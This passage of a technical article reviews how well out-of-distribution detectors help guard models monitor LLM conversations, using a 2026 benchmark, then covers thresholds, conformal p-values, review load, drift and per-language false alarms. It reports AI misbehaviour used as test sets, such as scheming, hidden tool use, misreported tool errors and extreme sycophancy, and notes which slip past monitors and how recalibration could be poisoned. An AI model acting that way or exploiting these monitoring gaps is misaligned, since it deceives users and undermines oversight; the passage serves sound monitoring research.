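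| Safe, second | −2 | 70 | −2 | 5 | 33 |
| Unsafe, familiar | 3 | 55 | 3 | 8.5 | 30.5 |
| Unsafe, unfamiliar | −1 | 95 | −1 | 8.5 | 46.5 |

With λ = 0, the operator catches only the familiar unsafe conversation. With λ = 0.1, both unsafe conversations score above 7, so the operator catches both. With λ = 0.5, the familiar one scores below the second safe one, so the operator misses it. The rule would pick a λ just under 1/3, where the familiar conversation scores just above the threshold.

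### Results on the held-out failures

The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The perplexity detector is a copy of the model fine-tuned on safe conversations, and the Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's hidden representations. The ensemble has five guards.

| Test set | Guard | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
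|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
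| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without the familiar set | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which don't test generalisation. Without them, the guard's average falls from 38.8% to 31.3%, and the gain from adding both detectors rises from 6.9 to 7.9 points.

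Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. No method caught more than 14.7% of the failures in the missing-tool, hidden-tool or insecure-code sets. A model that rated conversations against written rules reached that figure on hidden tool use, but it caught far fewer failures than the guard overall.

Perplexity probably misses the tool failures because averaging over a long conversation dilutes the effect of a few odd tokens. Mahalanobis distance did somewhat better on them. When Feng and colleagues plotted the representations from a larger guard, familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance tended to bring the largest relative gains in recall on failures far from that line, including both kinds of tool failure and insecure code. But when recall starts near zero, even a large relative gain leaves nearly all of these failures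 undetected.

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard because its members' outputs were highly correlated. This doesn't quite test disagreement, though, because the ensemble's score was the highest of its five members' scores. That score is 0.9 whether one member gives 0.9 and the rest give 0.1, or all five give 0.9. Mutual information would distinguish these cases.

The gain from Mahalanobis distance also depended heavily on whether the representation came from the guard or the pretrained model, and on how the tokens were combined. Using the guard's last-token representation raised the published average by 6.0 points, while the five alternatives raised it by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues chose the last-token version because it worked better, and their published comparison consists mostly of results on the seven held-out sets. If those results guided the choice,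 part of the gain comes from tuning on the test data. It is reasonable to expect the last token to work best, since the guard makes its decision from it, but a test on new kinds of failure would show whether its advantage persists.

The false positive rate matters as well. At 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% it rose from 44.1% to 56.3%. These thresholds rest on few conversations. The safe test set has 2,160, so a rate of 0.5% means about 11 false alarms. (The paper's table for different rates also gives lower figures for the Mahalanobis monitors at 1% than its main results do, probably because of a copying mistake.)

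### False alarms on harmless Swahili

At the same threshold, the guard alone flagged none of MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The last monitor flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it was far more likely to flag a harmless change of language than a security flaw.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can matter among tens of thousands because they lie far from the rest, which increases the variance in their direction. For example, if 50,000 reference conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction and Swahili lies 100 units away in that direction, 20 Swahili examples add about 20 × 100² / 50,000, or 4, to the variance. The standard deviation rises from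 1 to √5, so the distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 100 standard deviations to about 45.

The same calculation applies to *unsafe* Swahili conversations, because they lie in the same direction. MOOD contains none, so its results don't show whether the detector could still catch them after the change. The results also don't show whether the guard gave the Swahili conversations low scores because they were safe or because it gives low scores to anything in that language.

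The fix also requires somebody to notice the problem and collect examples, and a service might need to do this for every language, file format and harmless trend among its users. At 7.6%, the Swahili speakers would still get more than seven times as many false alarms as everyone else.

### Bigger models

Feng and colleagues trained monitors on three model sizes from each of two families. The table gives the published averages, which include the familiar set.

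| Model | Guard alone | Guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

They claim that adding OOD detection helps more than making the guard 20 times larger. This holds for Qwen, where the smallest model with both detectors scored 36.7% and the largest guard alone scored 36.0%, but not for Gemma, where the corresponding scores were 34.8% and 40.4%.

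The largest Gemma monitor with both detectors did worse than the medium one, but Feng and colleagues still expect monitors to keep improving with size beyond the models tested. They suspect that the 27-billion-parameter model needed different training settings, which is plausible but untested. Three sizes per family are too few to extrapolate confidently, especially when one family breaks the pattern.

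### More varied training data

A real guard trains on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows, and this variety might be enough to make it generalise. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the test sets to the training data and measured recall on the others.

Some test sets resemble each other. Training on one kind of tool deception helps a guard detect the other, but this is little evidence that variety itself helps. The experiment therefore compared two arrangements. In the first, six guards each train on one additional kind of failure, and a conversation counts as caught if any of them flags it. In the second, a single guard trains on all six kinds. Both arrangements benefit from resemblances between test sets, so if the single guard does much better, the variety itself must have helped.

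These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Held-out failure | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard, six extra kinds | Original guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | 51.4% |
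| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |

The single guard did much better on hidden tool use and scheming but about the same or worse on the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

That is reasonable, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, which flags 1% of safe conversations, while six guards that each flag 1% may together flag up to 6%. Compared with the original guard, the varied training data helped on all seven sets. It also beat adding both OOD detectors on four of them, by a wide margin on three. It helped less reliably in other models. For example, the largest Qwen guard caught only 0.5% of hidden tool use after training on the other six kinds. A developer could combine varied training data with an OOD detector, but the published results don't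 include that combination.

### How far to trust MOOD

MOOD is a preprint from May 2026, and no independent group appears to have replicated its results. It tests only a few detectors, and its monitors use models from 2024. The operator's threshold, the weight λ and the reported recall on familiar failures all come from the same in-distribution test conversations. A service that copied the method would therefore probably see a false positive rate somewhat different from 1%.

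Because the held-out failures may be familiar from pretraining, a monitor could also do worse on something truly new.

A bigger weakness is that the only harmless OOD set differs from the harmful ones in language. In Feng and colleagues' example of scheming, the reply contains a labelled block of private reasoning. The OOD detector might score this format as unusual regardless of the reasoning's content, which could be checked by testing it on harmless replies with the same kind of block. The code and tool sets likewise need matching conversations in which the code is secure and the assistant reports tool errors honestly.

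### Other benchmarks

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides this kind of control. Its 3,010 test samples cover question answering, code and reasoning, and pair misbehaviour with harmless cases, so it can report both missed failures and false alarms. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 32,460 human-labelled samples across 15 unsafe categories. It found that different threats need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into a single guard. This may be why training one guard on six extra kinds of failure sometimes did worse than using six guards. The paper's system, which uses specialised guards, generalised better to unfamiliar data than the guards it was compared with.

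*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on conversations as they unfold. It compares two guard models and 14 ways of prompting a language model, with each monitor rating every message from 1 to 10 for suspicion. The conversations are synthetic, so the researchers also check that the results don't depend on which model wrote them.

None of these benchmarks repeats MOOD's experiment, and their scores are hard to compare with its recall. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, for example, uses probes to detect 18 signs of misaligned reasoning and reports an AUROC of 0.935 on out-of-distribution tests of five behaviours. If harmful and harmless conversations had normally distributed scores with equal spread, that AUROC would correspond to a recall of about 43% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with MOOD's 45.7%.

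*CorrectGuard* (2026) tests whether a monitor can detect a guard's mistakes, which is closer to what Guérin and colleagues recommend. It trains models to predict when a guard is wrong and tests them on 13 datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn. The baseline assumes that the guard is always right. A language model given examples of past decisions beat this baseline by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, though the benefit generally shrank as the guard became more accurate. For an operator who already has a guard, this may be a more useful test than whether an input is unfamiliar, but it requires enough labelled conversations to know when the guard was wrong.

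## Setting a threshold and acting on flags

An OOD score affects users only once the operator has chosen a threshold and decided what to do with inputs that reach it. Operators usually choose the threshold using only ID inputs. The shop takes 1,000 recent messages that its staff consider ordinary, scores them, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Ten of the 1,000 reach it, so the detector should flag about 1% of ordinary messages in future.

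The messages used to set the threshold must not be among the detector's reference texts. A nearest-neighbour detector would match each reference text to itself at a distance of zero, and a threshold based on those distances would flag almost every new message.

A threshold based on 1,000 messages is still fairly imprecise. If many shops set thresholds this way using different random samples, nine in ten would get a true false positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Using the hundredth-highest score from 10,000 messages narrows that range to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

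This procedure controls the false positive rate but not recall, which the operator can estimate only with OOD examples. The operator also has to choose a target false positive rate. The 5% rate common in research, and used in the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, would produce 50,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million ordinary requests daily.

### Conformal p-values

A *conformal p-value* replaces the raw score with its rank among the held-out scores, which are called calibration scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the standard formula. With n calibration scores, and higher scores for more unusual inputs, it is

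p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

If there are 999 calibration scores and four of them are at or above the new score, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. An ordinary message is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top five. If the shop flags every message with p ≤ 0.01, it will flag at most 1% of ordinary messages on average. This limit holds for any detector, even a useless one, which would flag very few OOD messages. The smallest possible p-value with 999 scores is 1/1000, so an operator who wants a false positive rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 calibration scores.

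The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means the calibration messages and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Changing traffic breaks this assumption. Suppose the shop calibrates in October and its customers start asking about gift receipts in December. December's ordinary messages may score higher than October's, and perhaps 4% of them will have p ≤ 0.01. Recalibrating on recent messages fixes this until the traffic changes again.

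Even if traffic doesn't change, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the shop could have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that it may not hold for someone with an unlucky set. They construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

### When nearly every request is ordinary

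The chance that a message is OOD depends on both its p-value and how common OOD messages are, so a p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean a 99.5% chance that the message is OOD.

Suppose a service gets one million requests a day, of which 0.1% are OOD. Its detector has a recall of 45%, close to the best average on the MOOD benchmark, and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 450 of the 1,000 OOD requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary ones, so about 4.3% of its flags are correct.

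The table shows results for different shares of OOD requests. The last column is calculated by assuming that a review takes two minutes and that each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews.

| Share of requests that are OOD | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% | 56 |
| 0.1% | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% | 58 |
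| 1% | 4,500 | 9,900 | 31.3% | 80 |
| 10% | 45,000 | 9,000 | 83.3% | 300 |

A detector with recall r and false positive rate f raises N[πr + (1 − π)f] flags on N requests, where π is the share of requests that are OOD. Half of the flags are correct when π = f/(r + f), which is about 2.2% here. When OOD requests are rarer than that, reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. If 0.1% of requests are OOD, finding each correct flag takes 23 reviews, or about 46 minutes. That might be reasonable for a medical service, but not for a shop that only wants to reject requests for recipes.

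An operator can also set the threshold by how many flags the staff can review. Ten reviewers can handle 1,800 flags a day, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.18%, and recall at that threshold will be lower than 45%. Another option is to run a second automatic check on the flagged inputs. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags, about 405 correct flags and 500 false alarms would remain, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. The second check has to make different mistakes from the first, so running a similar detector again would help much less.

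Statisticians often handle many tests at once with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. To keep that share to at most α in a batch of m inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal p-values depend on each other because they share one calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works on average despite this dependence.

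The procedure still has the base-rate problem. With a million requests, 999 calibration scores and α = 10%, it would need at least 10,000 requests with the smallest possible p-value to flag any. About 1,000 ordinary requests will have that p-value by chance, and there are only 1,000 OOD requests in total, so the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing. An operator would need a much larger calibration set and a detector that gives OOD requests extreme scores. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead derives bounds on the share of wrong flags in a particular batch, which matters more than the average to someone staffing one day's reviews.

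### Matching the action to the uncertainty

Some responses to a flag are useless if the flag has the wrong cause. More training won't reveal which of two things a customer meant, and a clarifying question won't teach the shop's assistant tenancy law. This suggests the following rules:

| What is high | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Data uncertainty | "Where is the replacement for the kettle I sent back?" | Ask a clarifying question |
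| Distributional uncertainty | "Can my landlord return to the flat while I am away?" | Decline, pass it to a person, or collect similar messages for training |
| Model uncertainty | A warranty question on which several fine-tuned models disagree | Use a stronger model, or train on more examples |

The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence for these rules is limited. Most studies of this kind use two signals, aleatoric (data) and epistemic uncertainty, so they don't test whether distributional and model uncertainty need different responses. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which doesn't concern text, treats high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar and sends it to a larger model. The rules in the table might send the same input to a person.

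Two studies sort text inputs into four groups by epistemic uncertainty and data uncertainty. They trust the model when both are low, collect training data when only epistemic uncertainty is high, ask for human review when only data uncertainty is high, and abstain when both are high. In *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), the model was more accurate on the human-review group than on any other, including the group where it was trusted. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports the best result for the review group, at 85.7%, compared with 65.3% for the abstain group and 56.6% for the data-collection group. These results suggest that the two uncertainties measure different things, but they give little reason to send ambiguous inputs to reviewers, since the model already handles those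 well.

#### Asking for clarification

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tested whether language models can judge for themselves when to answer, abstain or ask for clarification. They sampled ten answers from each model to each of 1,832 search questions, then showed the model its own answers and told it to choose among the three responses. Without this help, the models clarified or abstained on only 3% of questions. With it, and with a second round after any clarification, the best prompt for each of six models raised accuracy by 18.5 points on average. Accuracy was measured only on the questions a model answered, so part of the gain comes from declining hard ones.

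The models were poor at recognising ambiguity. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those it answered directly. Sometimes a model made up several answers and then invented an ambiguity to explain them, for example by citing film adaptations that don't exist. For four of the six models, the questions chosen for clarification were more often ambiguous when the model hadn't seen its ten answers.

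Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, found a similar bias. Their benchmark has 650 cases in which a model fails because a document is missing, the query is ambiguous, or the problem is too hard for it. The best of six models named the right cause in 55% of cases, while always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 38%. Llama-3-70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous queries but only 2% of the problems that were too hard for it. If a user clearly asks for yoga classes in New York and the document covers classes in London, a model may ask whether the user meant London. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

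The question alone might give a better signal of ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) generates possible readings of a question rather than answers. The best versions of this method detected ambiguity better than answer-based methods and used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output tokens. The method also avoids mistaking gaps in the model's knowledge for ambiguity. Ambiguity can also be mistaken for a gap in knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes earlier work in which uncertainty scores based on ensembles or repeated answers did little better than chance at predicting errors on ambiguous questions.

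#### Using a stronger model

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested escalation from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 1.7 billion. Alone, the models answered 49.5% and 67.5% of questions correctly. Sending the 20% of questions with the highest entropy to the larger model raised accuracy to 53.9%, but sending a random 20% raised it to 53.0%, so most of the gain came from using the larger model more often. A score based on reordering the answer options raised accuracy to 56.7%, but needed an extra run for every question. For the same computation, the system could send 51% of questions to the larger model by entropy and reach 61.3%.

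None of these experiments shows that model uncertainty in particular is the right signal for escalation, because entropy also includes data uncertainty. A stronger model can't fix an ambiguous question, so an operator could ask for clarification first and escalate only if the answer is still uncertain.

### When the signals conflict

A classifier can be confident about a message, such as the landlord question, that a distance score marks as unfamiliar. The distance score should take priority here, because the classifier's confidence only compares the three labels with each other. *CRC-Router* (2026), a paper on medical systems, also warns that a router based on confidence alone may accept far-OOD cases, so it combines several signals.

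Data and distributional uncertainty can also both be high. For example, "Does that apply to the flat as well?" is ambiguous and may have nothing to do with shopping. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) handles this case in a facial-expression classifier by rejecting any input with high epistemic uncertainty, however ambiguous it is, so that OOD images don't reach reviewers as merely ambiguous faces. This cautious rule works well where a wrong answer could do harm. In a shop, the assistant can ask a clarifying question first, since this takes little time and the reply may reveal whether the customer is asking about a delivery or a lease. It can then decline if the question is about a lease.

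Separate thresholds are useful only if the signals are reasonably independent. If inputs that score high on one type of uncertainty nearly always score high on the other, almost every input falls into "trust" or "abstain", and a single score would work as well.

### Refusing the worst inputs first

OOD inputs don't always lead to bad outputs, so refusing all of them would lose some good answers. In their 2022 work on the BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the quality of each output and refuse the worst, which they call *selective generation*. They took summaries of 400 texts, 100 each from the BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit and chat transcripts, and had three people rate each summary from 1 to 5.

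They compared the ratings with perplexity and relative Mahalanobis distance. The table gives Kendall's correlation with the ratings, which is 1 when a score ranks the summaries exactly as people did and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The signs are set so that higher is better.

| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
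| Perplexity and distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Regression on perplexity and both distances | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Distance was nearly useless for ranking summaries of BBC articles, but it did well on the mixture because summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text were usually worse. Perplexity showed the opposite pattern, and its correlation with quality fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chat transcripts. It therefore makes sense to combine the two, most simply by adding their percentile ranks. A summary in the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 115, so the system refuses it before one in the 60th and 30th, which scores 90. Unlike the regression, adding ranks doesn't require quality scores for a sample of outputs.

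Ren and colleagues then refused a growing share of the texts and measured the average quality of the remaining summaries. The area under the curve of quality against refusal rate was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for distance, 0.478 for the added ranks and 0.481 for the regression. The regression beat perplexity by only about 5%. With the combined score, they refused Reddit stories and chat transcripts first and kept almost all the BBC and CNN articles until the refusal rate passed 30%. Two of the three CNN articles that the score ranked worst had the summary "All images are copyrighted".

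A missed OOD input isn't always a problem. In the translation results, the detectors missed the legal texts, but the model translated them well, and the combined score correctly ranked them among the last to refuse. Distance alone was better than perplexity only when the system refused more than about 65% of inputs. Few services would accept that rate, and perplexity is the better single score for a translation service that refuses a few percent.

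Hofmann and colleagues later detected OOD articles much better in the same BBC setting, but they didn't measure how much refusing inputs based on their score would improve quality. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method that lets a model stop partway through an answer that is going badly. On GSM8K math problems, the remaining answers were 92% accurate when the system abstained on 10% of problems and 99% accurate when it abstained on 90%. These problems are ordinary for such a model, so the result is about catching errors more than detecting unfamiliar inputs.

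The last figure also shows why accuracy can't be interpreted without the share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at the same answer rate, because a weaker system might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

### One odd message or a different stream

A single recipe sent to the shop is OOD, but it doesn't mean the shop's traffic has changed. Traffic can also change without any message being unusual enough to flag. For example, if many more customers start asking about delivery delays, each message may score only slightly higher than before.

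The test for one message is its own p-value. To test the stream, the shop can average the p-values of a whole day's messages. For ordinary traffic, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average should be close to 0.5. With m messages in the day and n in the calibration set, the standard error of the average is about

0.289 × √(1/m + 1/n)

For 1,000 messages a day and a calibration set of 10,000, the standard error of the daily average is 0.0096. An average of 0.45 is more than five standard errors below 0.5, which is strong evidence of drift even if the detector flagged barely more messages than usual.

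Leaving out the 1/n causes extra false alarms, because every p-value depends on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculated that with Fisher's method, another way to combine p-values, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time when the day's batch is three times as large as the calibration set. Even a correct 5% test would raise about 18 false alarms a year if the shop ran it daily, so a limit of 0.1% makes more sense.

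The average doesn't show which messages changed or whether the change matters, so somebody has to read a sample. If the cause is Christmas, the shop may only need to recalibrate, but a new product line may require more training. The test also can't detect when only the right answers change, for example because the shop has shortened its returns period.

### Updating the reference set

Recalibrating on recent traffic can make the detector miss outliers if that traffic already contains similar ones. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration messages are jailbreaks that score higher than every ordinary message. A new message is flagged at p ≤ 0.01 only if at most nine calibration scores equal or exceed its own. A similar jailbreak must therefore score in the top ten of the 21 jailbreaks to be flagged, so the detector misses about half of them. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference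 Data* (2025) reports that, on real data too, outliers in the calibration set usually make the test too cautious about flagging. An attacker could exploit this by sending many slightly odd messages before the next recalibration.

Recalibrating only on messages that the detector didn't flag has the opposite problem. If the shop sets a 1% threshold, discards the flagged messages, and recalibrates on the rest, the new threshold also flags 1% of the remaining messages. The tenth threshold set this way flags 9.6% of all messages, even though the traffic hasn't changed.

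The safer method is to draw a random sample of all traffic, including flagged messages, and have people remove harmful and off-topic messages before adding the rest to the reference set. Waiting a few weeks gives staff time to learn about new attacks in the sample. The shop should also keep a fixed collection of messages the detector ought to flag, and return to the previous reference set if recall on that collection falls after an update. If the update adds harmless Swahili messages, as in the MOOD tests, the collection should include unsafe Swahili ones.

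### Whose messages get flagged

An overall false positive rate of 1% can hide a far higher rate for a small group. If 98% of the shop's customers write in English and have a rate of 0.5%, while the other 2% write in Swahili and have a rate of 25.5%, the overall rate is still 1%. Swahili speakers then receive just over half of all the false alarms.

The shop can fix this by comparing Swahili messages only with Swahili calibration scores. It needs at least 99 of those scores to flag anything at a 1% rate, and many more to set a precise threshold. Checking the threshold also takes data, because even if the detector flags none of 300 harmless Swahili messages, the shop can only be about 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below 1%. Recall can still differ between languages when their false positive rates are equal. If harmless Swahili messages have widely spread scores, the Swahili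 threshold will be high and more OOD messages will pass.

Ganguly and colleagues report stable AUROCs across languages, but one shared threshold could still flag harmless messages more often in some languages than in others. If every score in one language rose by 2, the AUROC within that language would stay the same, but more of its harmless messages would cross the threshold.

### How long a flag can wait

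An operator who scores replies as well as prompts must either hold back each reply until it has been scored or risk showing users part of it before it is flagged. Ganguly and colleagues measured a small overhead for their detector, but they did so in a research test rather than on live traffic, and the figure excludes human review.

Review usually takes much longer than scoring. In the earlier example with 10,440 flags a day, a team of 50 reviewers instead of 58 could handle only 9,000. The backlog would grow by 1,440 flags a day, and after a week it would exceed a full day's work. Customers can't wait that long for an answer about a kettle, so the assistant would have to decline immediately or answer with a warning, and the reviews would serve only to improve later versions.

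Reviewers work faster if they can see what triggered a flag. Ren and colleagues remove one sentence at a time from an article and measure how much the article's OOD score falls. In their example, this picked out tweets and emojis embedded in a news article, which a reviewer could dismiss in seconds.
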